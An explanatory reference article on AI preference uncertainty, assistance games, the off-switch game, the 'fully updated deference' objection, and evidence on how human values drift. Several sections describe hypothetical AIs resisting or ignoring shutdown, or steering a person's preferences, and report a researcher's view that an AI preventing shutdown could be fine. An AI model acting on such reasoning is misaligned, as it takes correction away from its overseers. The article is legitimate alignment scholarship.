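# Changing and influenceable human preferences as a source of lasting AI uncertainty

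## Why an AI's uncertainty about preferences matters, and why it might run out

An AI system has preference uncertainty when its job is to satisfy a person's preferences but it does not know exactly what they are. A preference here is how a person ranks or values outcomes at a given time. Formal models represent it as a reward function, which gives each outcome a number. Some alignment researchers regard the uncertainty as a safety feature. An AI that might be wrong about what someone wants can do better by letting that person approve its plans, correct it or switch it off, even when it could act on its own estimate. This behaviour is called deference.

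As an AI learns more about a person, it gains less by deferring to them, and critics argue that a capable AI would eventually gain nothing. But if people's preferences keep changing, the AI may always have something left to learn, and so a lasting reason to let people correct it. This argument holds only if several separate assumptions are true.

### Assistance games

People usually build an AI by defining an objective for it to pursue. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that this approach cannot keep working, because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. A capable machine with a fixed objective also has a reason to resist interference. For example, a robot sent for coffee cannot fetch it if it is switched off, so it has a reason to protect its off switch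 even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation.

Russell's alternative rests on three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the idea into a game between a person and an AI, which most researchers now call an assistance game. At the start, a parameter θ that describes the person's preferences is drawn at random. The person sees θ, but the AI knows only how likely each value was. At every step, both act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The AI revises its belief about θ as it watches the person act.

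Because the payoff is shared, the person has a reason to teach and the AI has a reason to learn, without anyone programming either motive. One example concerns office supplies. The person makes two items, and then the AI makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples. An AI that began with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and assumed she had made what she liked better, would infer that θ was below one half, with an average of 0.25. It would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, and an AI that interprets this as near-indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

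Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the AI can play optimally using only the current state of the world and its current belief about θ. That belief contains everything the AI has learned from the person. Once the belief stops changing, any behaviour that depended on those changes stops too.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the framework to shutdown. The AI is considering an action but does not know its value to the person, U. It can act immediately, for a payoff of U, or switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to either allow it (U) or switch the AI off (0). She knows U, and in the basic version she is rational, so she allows the action exactly when U is not negative.

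Russell illustrates the game with a hotel booking, and *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through the example. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, all equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks, Alice will say yes with 60% probability, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and otherwise she will say no, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

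Deferring beats booking by 8 because, four times in ten, Alice refuses a booking that would have left her worse off by 20 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a rational person, deferring is never worse than the AI's best alternative, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be good but could also be bad.

The size of the advantage depends on what Rob believes. In Neth's second case, Rob is already 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. The same arithmetic applies to narrower beliefs.

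| Rob's belief about the booking's value | Book at once | Defer | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| exactly 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

When Rob is certain, asking loses its advantage, and Rob is indifferent between asking and booking. The advantage is already gone one row earlier, when Rob still doesn't know whether the booking is worth 1 or 19, because no answer Alice could sensibly give would change what Rob does. Uncertainty gives a reason to defer only when resolving it could change the decision.

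Indifference is also a weak thing to rely on. If Rob knows that the booking is worth 10, and knows too that Alice mistakenly refuses good proposals one time in ten, then asking is worth 9 and Rob does better to go ahead without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an AI certain of the person's preferences finds deferring optimal only if she never errs. For an AI whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derived the gain from deferring as

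Δ = σ² × (responsiveness) − |μ| × (chance of being overruled).

Responsiveness is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow an action as its value to her rises, and overruling means that she rejects the AI's own best guess. As the AI learns, σ² shrinks, and so does the only term that favours deference. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the other term does not shrink to zero as well, so the gain from deferring becomes negative.

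Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants. If a designer keeps the AI more uncertain than that, it has a stronger incentive to defer but does its job worse, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose among. Doubt that the evidence warrants would not cause this loss, which is a large part of why changing preferences are attractive as a source of uncertainty.

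Michael Cohen, in *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, points out that what matters is how much the AI expects to learn. An AI may be very unsure which reward function is true, but if it thinks no future observation will change its belief, it will act as if its goal were the average of all the candidates. Russell says the same of uncertainty that nothing can resolve. Cohen adds, citing a theorem about Bayesian agents, that the information such an agent expects to gain from its own course of action falls to zero rather quickly.

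### The problem of fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, Rob can find out what Alice wants only by asking her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a limitation, because an AI with another source of information might have an incentive to disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. In the hotel example, suppose Rob can work out the booking's exact value to Alice from records of her past trips. Before Rob looks, checking the records and then deciding is worth 18, the same as asking, because Rob will book only if the value turns out to be positive. Asking adds nothing, and it is the worse plan if it takes a minute of Alice's time.

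Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long worked on shutdown and correction, made this into a general objection. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, sets it out with an AI that considers three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, equally likely to be the right one. No single outcome does well on all three. The AI leans towards U₁, starts work, and sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It takes this as evidence against U₁ and is left with even odds on U₂ and U₃. It can press on with U₁ regardless, gamble on U₂ or on U₃, aim for a compromise outcome c, or shut down and leave matters to the humans, who know which function is right. Shutting down beats the compromise when

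½U₂(c) + ½U₃(c) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃),

where v₂ and v₃ are what the humans would achieve in the world where U₂ or U₃ is right. The humans can be much clumsier than the AI and the inequality can still hold, so long as what is good by U₂ tends to be bad by U₃. It can also fail. If the only candidates are "paperclips" and "staples", a universe half full of each probably scores better than anything humans would plausibly do.

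The case for deference looks fairly strong so far. The objection is that the AI could instead avoid shutdown, gather all the evidence there is about which function is right, and then optimise that function. It would then know what the humans know and have more power than they do to act on it. Such an AI is fully updated, which means it has learned all it can about its target, the preferences its designers built it to satisfy, and gains nothing more by deferring. An AI that foresees reaching that position also has a reason to resist shutdown today.

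One fix discussed on Arbital is to make the AI believe that it cannot learn the right function by watching people. This undercuts the AI's original reason for deferring. It was willing to defer to humans because it thought their behaviour tracked the right function, and an observer can learn a function from behaviour that tracks it.

The AI can have the same incentive to stay switched on in a longer game. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (CIRL abbreviates the original name for assistance games) extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds with two possible actions. The AI proposes one of them, and the person tells it to shut down. It now knows that this action was bad, but the other might be good and 99 rounds remain, so it prefers to sit idle for a round and then propose the other action. Giving the person a "wait" button alongside the off switch easily fixes this problem, but it doesn't help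 against an AI that no longer expects to learn anything from her.

### Is a fully updated AI a problem?

If Rob really knows what Alice wants, she loses nothing when Rob stops asking.

Problems arise if the AI updates to the wrong answer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines an AI that has somehow acquired the goal of filling the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI doesn't know which colour that is, so it asks. Once it learns that the answer is red, it has no reason to consult humans again.

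*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a sign error in the code leads an AI to ignore a shutdown order. The AI chooses between an action worth 1 and a riskier one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the person's preferences. There is a 10% chance that the error turns the −50 into +54 in the AI's copy of the reward function. The faulty AI still does not know which preferences the person has, but the risky action looks best either way, so it ignores her order to shut down. In 5% of games it does this when the risky action is really worth −50, and these losses are enough to make the expected value of the game negative whatever she does. Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown order raises the expected value to 0.9, at least until the AI finds a way around the button. Carey explains that the theorems about deference do not cover this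 case because they assume that the AI's beliefs are the correct ones given the evidence.

Defenders of assistance games answer that this is a complaint about bad specifications. They argue that a learner with an accurate model of people, whose starting beliefs don't rule out the truth, will learn roughly what people want and is then right not to defer. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who doubts the approach on other grounds, says in a comment on Cohen's post that he does not find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling. In his view, if the other difficulties were solved, the AI would prevent people from shutting it down, and this would be fine. It would be "aligned but not corrigible", where "corrigible" means that a system accepts correction.

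Russell made a similar argument in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, which the Astral Codex Ten essay reproduces. He argued that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. If they had ruled out the exact truth but allowed for something 0.1% off, people would probably still do far better than by their own efforts. Yudkowsky replied that the AI need not become certain of anything. It stops exploring once it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering, and he thinks that every learning rule anyone knows how to write down would by then have settled on something far from what people value. According to the essay, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of what humans want that can't be corrected.

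Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The AI still has to work out what the person wants, which Christiano considers a wide-open problem. To do better than the person, it must decide which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. A model that predicts her perfectly can't identify them, because it reproduces the mistakes along with everything else. For example, someone might set an alarm for six every night and sleep until eight every morning. She may want to get up early and fail, or she may want the sleep and like going to bed with good intentions. Her behaviour fits both explanations, and seeing more of it would not show which is right.

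So even if the AI starts out uncertain, somebody still has to correctly specify how it should infer what people want from the evidence. The defenders' point still holds, because a well-specified learner would be right to stop asking. But nobody yet knows how to specify one for the full range of human wants. If the specification is wrong, people would need the AI's deference to fix it, and the AI may well have stopped deferring by the time they notice the error.

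### A target that moves

These arguments all treat the person's preferences as settled before the AI arrives. The original assistance game defines θ as a set of "static reward parameters", and the off-switch game draws U once. Most current work does the same. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give the person a single goal for the whole game. They identify a class of games in which an AI that expects her to be teaching it can learn that goal after one step, which is about as fast as its uncertainty could run out. They count this fast learning in favour of deference, since the person can then redirect the AI whatever it believed at the outset.

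Russell lists the plasticity of human preferences among the important open problems for his approach. If θ changes over time, an AI that was fully updated last year may no longer be, and its reason to defer might last as long as people's preferences keep changing. This would not fix a faulty learning procedure, since an AI that mistakes sleeping in for a considered wish will make the same mistake next year. But it might keep the AI responsive to human input, provided that four conditions all hold.

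1. **People's preferences keep changing in ways the AI cannot foresee.** Preference drift is change that would happen without the AI's influence, and the premise concerns the part of it that comes as news. If Alice goes off city hotels every winter, Rob can learn the pattern once and need not ask again.

2. **The AI's target moves with them.** What the AI is supposed to satisfy has to be what people want as they change. If Rob's job is to satisfy the preferences Alice had on the day she bought the software, Rob can finish learning those however different she later becomes.

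3. **People's corrections carry the new information, and it is enough to alter decisions.** Alice's approvals and refusals have to reflect what has changed in her, and the change has to be large enough to turn some good bookings into bad ones or the reverse. A hotel that drops in value from 20 to 15 is still worth booking.

4. **The AI has no reason to stop or steer the change.** Some preferences are influenceable, meaning that the AI's own actions can alter them. Neth notes that the standard proof that information is worth having assumes that getting it leaves one's preferences as they were, whereas Rob's proposal might change Alice's. The premise is that Rob gains nothing by using such influence, whether to hold her tastes where they are or to nudge them towards hotels that are easier to book. Russell suspects that the algorithms that choose what people see on social media already gain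 by something of the kind.

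## What counts as a change of preference, and how much people change

The hope that an AI will always have more to learn depends on people changing what they want in ways the AI could not have foreseen. People often change what they choose, but choices can change while preferences stay the same, and an AI mostly observes behaviour.

### Five explanations for one change in behaviour

Suppose Rob, the assistant that books Alice's hotels, also orders her dinners. For two years she has asked for meat most nights, and in June she stops. She may have come to care about animals, which would be a change in what she values, but four other explanations also fit her orders.

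| What changed | Example | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Her values | She now minds that animals die for her food | She refuses meat whatever she learns about health or price, and stops buying leather |
| Her beliefs | She always wanted a healthy heart, and has read that red meat is bad for it | She goes back to meat on learning that the article was wrong |
| Her circumstances | She never wants heavy food in hot weather | She goes back in autumn, as she did last year |
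| The way Rob asks | Rob's menu now lists vegetarian dishes first | She goes back when Rob restores the old menu |
| Her experience | She would always have preferred lentil curry, but had never tried it | The switch follows her first few curries, and then her orders settle |

Rob can't run most of these tests by looking at Alice's past orders. He has to wait, or change something and see what she does. He can infer that her values changed largely by ruling out the other explanations, and even then he could be wrong. If Alice gives up meat because an article says it is bad for her heart, and the article turns out to be wrong five years later, she may have lost her taste for meat by then.

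Psychologists and economists have documented all of these effects. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that hunger and arousal alter how impatient people are and how they judge risks. People also view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the odds are identical, and their preferences depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or price the options. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking a question helps to form the answer. That kind of variation could keep Rob's estimate from ever settling, but it is a poor reason for him to defer to Alice, because if her order depends on which dish comes first, her correction may depend on it too.

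If a preference ranks fully described outcomes, then strictly only the change in values is a change of preference. Alice can prefer steak to salad on cold evenings and salad to steak on hot ones all her life without her preferences changing. The other explanations still matter to Rob, because he has to order dinner tonight whichever is true.

Formal models can blur the difference between a change in what someone wants and a change in what she believes. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) models a person learning to operate a robot arm. A single set of numbers, updated by what she observes, represents whatever is changing in her mind, which can be how much she cares about different parts of the task, which goal she is heading for, or how she thinks the arm moves. The researchers choose which of these the numbers represent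 before they fit the model, and the data contain only positions and actions. In one of their examples, a person sets off towards one goal and switches after realising that another is easier to reach. A model that tracks only goals would record this as a change in what she wants, when she had actually learned a fact about the task.

### Could tastes be fixed after all?

*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) argues that economists should stop explaining behaviour by changes in taste. It compares tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. In its model, households combine the things they buy with time and skill to produce what they ultimately value, such as health, social distinction or the enjoyment of music. Their tastes for these things stay fixed, while the cost of producing them changes.

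Music was their first example. The enjoyment someone gets from it, M, depends on the time she spends listening, t, and on a stock of skill, S, that earlier listening has built up:

M = M(t, S), where S grows with past enjoyment.

In Stigler and Becker's account, the more music a person has listened to, the more she enjoys each hour of it. Because the same enjoyment now takes less time, she consumes more of it, but her taste for it hasn't changed. Past heroin use, by contrast, reduces the euphoria that a given dose produces. Someone who wants almost as much euphoria even when it takes more heroin to produce will therefore take more of the drug while getting less euphoria from it. They treated advertising as information, true or false, about what a product will do, and explained fashion by a constant desire for distinction, which different clothes satisfy in different years.

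The change in Alice's dinners fits this scheme easily. Perhaps she has learned to enjoy vegetables, or her friends have started to admire vegetarians. Even a change of conscience fits, if she always wanted to avoid causing suffering and has only now found out how farms treat animals.

The main objection to Stigler and Becker's thesis that tastes are stable is that no behaviour could disprove it, because a researcher can always suppose that some hidden condition changed instead. Stigler and Becker accepted that they had no direct proof and asked readers to judge the thesis by its usefulness. It does predict, for example, that a permanent change in people's surroundings will alter young people's behaviour more than old people's, because older people have more invested in their existing habits and fewer years to benefit from new ones. But Stigler and Becker also acknowledged that they had "partly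 translated" unstable tastes into other variables.

For Rob, this translation moves the uncertainty without removing it. Let the value to Alice of dish x at time t be

U(f(x, Sₜ)),

where U is her fixed taste, Sₜ is everything relevant about her skills, beliefs and surroundings, and f gives what she gets out of the dish under those conditions. Rob could know U perfectly and still order the wrong dinner, because he doesn't know Sₜ. If Sₜ depends only on what she has eaten before, Rob has the records and can work it out. If it depends on what a friend told her last night, he can't. Calling her tastes fixed doesn't settle how much of the change is predictable.

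The description does affect how Rob should treat Alice's corrections and what counts as influence. If Alice has stopped eating meat because of a mistaken belief about her heart, Rob may know better than she does, and her refusal is evidence about that belief more than about her values. Stigler and Becker held that false advertising leaves tastes intact, so in their view an AI could talk Alice out of eating meat with invented statistics without changing her preferences. Anyone worried about AI systems steering people would need to watch Sₜ as closely as U.

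### Inferring the preferences of someone who is still learning

The remaining explanation in Alice's case, that she is finding out what she likes, can also be modelled mathematically. Methods for inferring preferences from behaviour usually assume that the person already acts about as well as she can. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, a learner with a fixed reward function repeatedly chooses an action and experiences its reward. A predictor sees only the actions and has to estimate the reward function.

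The first case is a "no-regret" learner. Her regret is the total reward she has missed by not choosing the best action from the start, and the only assumption is that her average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The predictor can then learn which action is best by guessing that it is whatever she did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and her total regret after T steps is at most f(T), acting on these guesses loses at most 1 + f(T) in total reward compared with always choosing the best action.

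The predictor can't in general learn anything more. Suppose Alice orders lentil curry every night. She may like all the dishes equally, or she may like only curry. In either case she has no regret. Both reward functions produce the same orders, so whatever Rob guesses, his guess will be far from at least one of them, and his total error grows in proportion to the number of nights. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no prediction method can avoid this. Rob's ignorance does no harm while curry is on the menu, but when the restaurant runs out, he has no idea what to order instead.

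More is possible if the learner's mistakes are informative. A "Boltzmann-rational" learner chooses better options more often but not always, with probabilities that depend on how much better she currently thinks they are. Her estimates approach the true rewards over time. The predictor can then count how often she chooses each action and read off the differences in reward:

R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) × ln(frequency of a / frequency of b),

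where β measures how reliably she picks what she thinks is better. If β is 1 and Alice's last hundred dinners were 60 curries, 30 steaks and 10 salads, Rob would put curry 0.69 above steak, and steak 1.10 above salad. Her occasional steaks tell him what to order when there is no curry.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method works even though the early orders come from someone who doesn't yet know her own tastes. If her accumulated error grows like the square root of the number of meals, Rob's grows only slightly faster, so his average error per meal tends to zero. The guarantee applies only once she has tried every dish, and it is weak for dishes she hardly ever orders. Rob must also know β. They note that real people don't fit the model exactly, since a perfect Boltzmann learner would have to estimate every reward correctly.

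Watching someone learn can be more informative than watching an expert. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) describes a person with two buttons, one of which usually gives an apple and the other a banana. In the extreme case where each button gives either fruit half the time, someone who knows the odds has no reason to prefer one button, so her choices reveal nothing about her taste. Someone still learning the odds who presses a button and gets an apple will tend to press it again if she likes apples and switch if she doesn't. An observer who sees both the presses and the fruit can learn her taste from how her behaviour changes.

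But the observer has to realise that the person is learning. Giles and Chan simulated people moving around a small grid with 25 possible reward functions, so an observer initially gave the true one a 4% chance. After 181 demonstrations, an observer who mistook a learner for an expert still gave it barely more than 4%. Mistaking an expert for a learner reduced accuracy to a similar degree. Getting the details of the learning process wrong mattered much less, as long as the observer allowed for learning.

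These results depend on a fixed reward function. If Alice's values are drifting, her orders may move from steak to curry just as they would if she were learning what she likes, and counting every past order equally would give Rob a blend of her old and new tastes. An AI that mistakes drift for learning will expect her choices to settle and may stop asking too early. If it mistakes learning for drift, it will keep asking after she has made up her mind.

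### How much people's values change

Panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, give the best evidence of lasting change. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. Participants rated the importance of nine broad values, such as security, power and self-direction (independent thought and action).

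The researchers checked whether people who cared more than others about a value at one time still did so later. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same place in the ranking, and 0 that early answers did not predict later ones. Over twelve years the correlation averaged 0.441 across the nine values. It was already as low as 0.532 between the first two surveys, which were only a year apart, so most of the apparent reshuffling was there within a year and grew only slowly afterwards.

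Much of the change measured in the first year is probably noise from passing moods, careless answers and questions that people interpret differently each time, since few people overhaul their values in a year and then hold them nearly steady for a decade. A rough correction is to assume that noise alone keeps the one-year correlation below 1, and to divide the twelve-year correlation by it. This gives an underlying correlation of about 0.83 over the twelve years, so people's values at the start would account for about two-thirds of the variation in their values at the end. The correction probably makes values look somewhat more stable than they are, because it counts any real change in the first year as noise.

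Younger people changed most. Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ordered the nine values in 2008 and in 2020. The correlation between the two orderings averaged 0.64 for Baby-boomers and 0.48 for Millennials. Millennials came to care more about security and self-direction, and less about power and stimulation.

Two German panels show a similar pattern over longer periods. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, and used 26 years of data on 19,566 people from the general population. In both groups, all the values measured changed up to about age 40. People came to care more about others' welfare and about order and tradition, and less about status and success. Openness to change fell in the general population, but rose and fell at different ages among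 the activists. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, the Dutch and German projects were the only two to follow adult values with a true lifespan approach, so nobody knows how far the pattern extends beyond north-western Europe.

Stigler and Becker predicted this age pattern, but their explanation isn't the only one that fits it. Young adults also go through more events, such as leaving home or having children, that could change what they value.

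### Attitudes to risk and delay

An AI that books hotels or manages savings needs to know more specific things than a person's values, such as how much risk they will accept. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined repeated measurements of risk preference from 579,114 people, taken with 358 measures. They estimated the reliability of each type of measure, which is the share of the differences between people that isn't random error.

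| Type of measure | Example | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | "Are you generally willing to take risks?" | 0.61 |
| Reported behaviour | Number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 |
| Task | Choosing between lotteries | 0.25 |

When people repeated tasks that measure attitude to risk, such as choosing between lotteries, their scores differed almost as much after a short interval as after a long one. Noise would produce this pattern, so the many people who scored differently the second time may not have changed their attitude to risk. Repeated self-ratings and reports of behaviour agreed well over short intervals but less well as the years passed, which looks more like gradual change in preference. Self-ratings were most stable in middle age.

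The measures also correlated only weakly with one another, at 0.17 on average and about 0.1 or less between measures of different types. Bagaïni and colleagues found that unreliable measurement explained very little of the variation in these correlations, and they question whether the measures capture a single preference. So an AI that inferred Alice's attitude to risk from her investments might find that she described herself quite differently, and waiting would not resolve the disagreement because it was there from the start.

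Preferences about delay change more predictably. Kanwal and Tran describe how people usually plan to wait for the larger of two rewards when both are far off, then take the smaller one when it is about to become available. Alice might ask on Sunday for salads all week and want a burger on Wednesday evening. Rob will see her reverse herself repeatedly, but after a few weeks he should be able to predict it. He still has to decide whether to serve the salad she planned on or the burger she now wants, and predicting her better doesn't settle that.

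### How much change people expect

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) found evidence that people underestimate how much they will change, so an AI may not be able to learn how long to rely on people's instructions by asking them. Across six studies of more than 19,000 people, they asked some participants how much they had changed in the past ten years and others how much they expected to change in the next ten. They compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger expected. This held for personality, values, and simple preferences such as a favourite food or type of holiday.

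In another of the studies, 170 people said how much they would pay for a concert. Those who imagined seeing their current favourite band in ten years would pay $129 on average, compared with $80 for those who imagined seeing their favourite band from ten years ago within the next week. The payments were hypothetical, but the gap suggests that people overestimate how long their present tastes will last.

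The psychologist and writer Christian Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of their former selves. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to check those memories against a separate survey, which measured the personalities of 3,808 American adults twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, measured change scored 0.52, remembered change 0.51 and predicted change 0.65. This seems to show that people remembered past change accurately but predicted too little future change.

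The check is weaker than it looks, because the Americans answered twice, a decade apart, and ordinary inconsistency lowered their score, as it did in the Dutch panel. The other participants answered for both dates in one sitting, so their answers were less affected by such noise. The Americans therefore probably changed less than one would infer from their score of 0.52, and the other participants may have remembered more change than actually occurred.

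The science writer David Berreby reports another objection, from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Someone can expect to change in some way and still sensibly predict that each taste will stay the same, because the current favourite is the best guess for any one of them. This is a good reply to the results on favourite foods and holidays, but it doesn't explain a follow-up study in which 1,163 people estimated only how much they had changed, or would change, as a person overall. They too expected less change than older people remembered. People probably do underestimate how much they will change, though by less than the published figures, so if Rob asks Alice whether he can stop checking her preferences, she may say yes too readily.

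### Does choosing change what people like?

Asking people to choose may also affect what they want. In the standard experiment, participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Psychologists long took this as evidence that people adjust their preferences to fit their choices.

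*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) pointed out that people could rate two options equally, choose one, and then rate it higher without any change in preference. Suppose Alice has always liked curry slightly more than risotto, but her ratings are rough and she gives both 6 out of 10. She is then more likely to choose curry, and more likely to rate it above risotto the second time, because of a small difference that her first rating missed.

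Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was wrong as stated, although a narrower version holds. Other researchers redesigned the experiment. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, participants chose between holiday destinations blind, so existing preferences could not guide them, and their ratings still changed afterwards. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* reports a study in which people still rated destinations more highly three years after choosing them, but not if a computer had told them which to choose. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled experiments designed to avoid the flaw and concluded that the effect is real.

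This kind of change does little to keep an AI uncertain. Kanwal and Tran note that it occurs mostly when people's initial preferences are weak, and its direction is predictable because people come to like what they picked. After Alice has chosen curry over risotto a few times, Rob has more reason to be confident about what she will want next, partly because his asking her to choose strengthened her preference.

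### Which changes an AI could foresee

An AI could learn many of these patterns from data about other people before it met Alice. It could expect her to reverse her plans when temptation is close, to be influenced by the order of items on a menu, and to care more about security as she approaches 40. Patterns it can predict this way would not give it a lasting reason to consult her.

Population trends are a weaker guide to individuals. In Leijen and colleagues' statistical model, the importance of self-direction rose by about 0.017 points a year for a typical Millennial, but individual rates had a standard deviation of about 0.02. If those rates follow a bell curve, self-direction was becoming less important to about one Millennial in five. For Baby-boomers the average rise was only about 0.004 a year, so an AI that knew the trend could infer almost nothing about which way a particular 60-year-old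 was heading.

Even so, an AI could learn a person's own rate of change by watching her for several years. The model assumes that each person's values move in a straight line, which is easy to extend. Departures from that line would keep surprising an AI. Leijen and colleagues list some likely causes, including wars, economic crises, pandemics, marriage, parenthood and retirement. Rob might foresee a retirement years ahead, and perhaps a wedding, but he would not have foreseen a pandemic. Even when he knows an event is coming, he may not know how it will change someone's values. Two people can have a child in the same week and end up with quite different views about work, money and risk.

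## How much uncertainty drift leaves

An AI that could not foresee how having a child would change someone's preferences can still learn afterwards from that person's choices. How uncertain it remains depends on how fast people change in ways it did not foresee and how fast it learns about those changes. A simple model shows how these two rates combine.

### A preference that takes random steps

The model is an illustration made for this reference, and its numbers are not estimates of how fast real people change. Let θ be how much more Alice values a quiet hotel than a central one. Each period, θ takes a random step that is as likely to go up as down. The step's variance, or average squared size, is q. If q is 0.01, θ typically moves by about 0.1 a period. Rob can't predict any of the step, so all of q is fresh variance, meaning variance from changes he could not have foreseen.

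Each period, Rob sees Alice make a choice that reveals θ plus random noise of variance r. The noise stands for everything else that affects a single choice, such as a misread price.

Let P be the variance of Rob's error just before he sees a choice. His best response is to move his estimate a fraction K of the way towards what he sees, where

K = P / (P + r).

If his estimate and the new observation are equally reliable, he moves his estimate halfway to the observation. Combining them this way reduces the variance of his error to Pr / (P + r), which is smaller than both P and r.

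Suppose first that Alice's preferences never change, so q is 0. Each observation then adds 1/r to the reciprocal of Rob's variance. If he starts with no idea what θ is, his variance after n observations is r/n, which falls towards zero as n grows. The weight K on the newest observation is 1/n, so Alice's thousandth choice moves Rob's estimate only a thousandth of the way towards the value he observes.

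With drift, every step adds q to the variance before Rob's next observation. The observation removes P² / (P + r), and the variance settles when this equals what drift adds:

P² / (P + r) = q, which gives P = (q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2.

Just after each observation, the variance is P − q. Engineers and economists call this procedure the Kalman filter. *Maximum likelihood estimation of time series models* (Proietti and Luati, 2012) proves its general formulas, and *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (Donker van Heel and Shephard, 2025) gives the same settled values for r = 1.

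Here is Rob's variance just after an observation, with r = 1:

| Choices Rob has seen | Alice never changes | Alice drifts, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.126 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.095 |

However long Rob observes Alice, whose preferences drift, he remains about as unsure as if he had seen ten or eleven choices from someone whose preferences never change. His variance rises to 0.105 before each observation and falls back to 0.095 after it. The weight he gives her newest choice settles at about 9.5%, and a choice from seven periods ago counts half as much as today's. So in this model Rob never stops learning from her, as proponents of the argument from changing preferences hope.

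But the level at which the variance settles depends on Rob as well as on Alice.

| Situation | q | r | Variance before observing | Variance after observing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.01 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| Rob observes more precisely | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Rob forecasts 90% of the fresh variance | 0.001 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Both | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0037 | 0.0027 |

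Rob could get the more precise observations by seeing 100 choices per period instead of one, if the noise in each choice is independent. A more capable AI would probably both observe and forecast better. In the last row, doing both cuts the variance before observing to about 1/28 of what it was.

Forecasting the drift reduces Rob's uncertainty less than proportionally. When q is small compared with r, P is close to √(qr), so foreseeing nine-tenths of the fresh variance removes only about two-thirds of the uncertainty. Better observation can never bring P below q, because even if Rob knew yesterday's θ exactly, he would not know today's step. Rob therefore stays uncertain while any of the change surprises him, but his uncertainty has no fixed minimum, because better forecasting lowers q.

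### Why only surprises count

The fresh variance is not a fact about Alice alone. Two AIs could watch the same person and be surprised to different degrees, because one of them knows more. Alice's next preference is

θ next = θ now + change Rob forecast + surprise.

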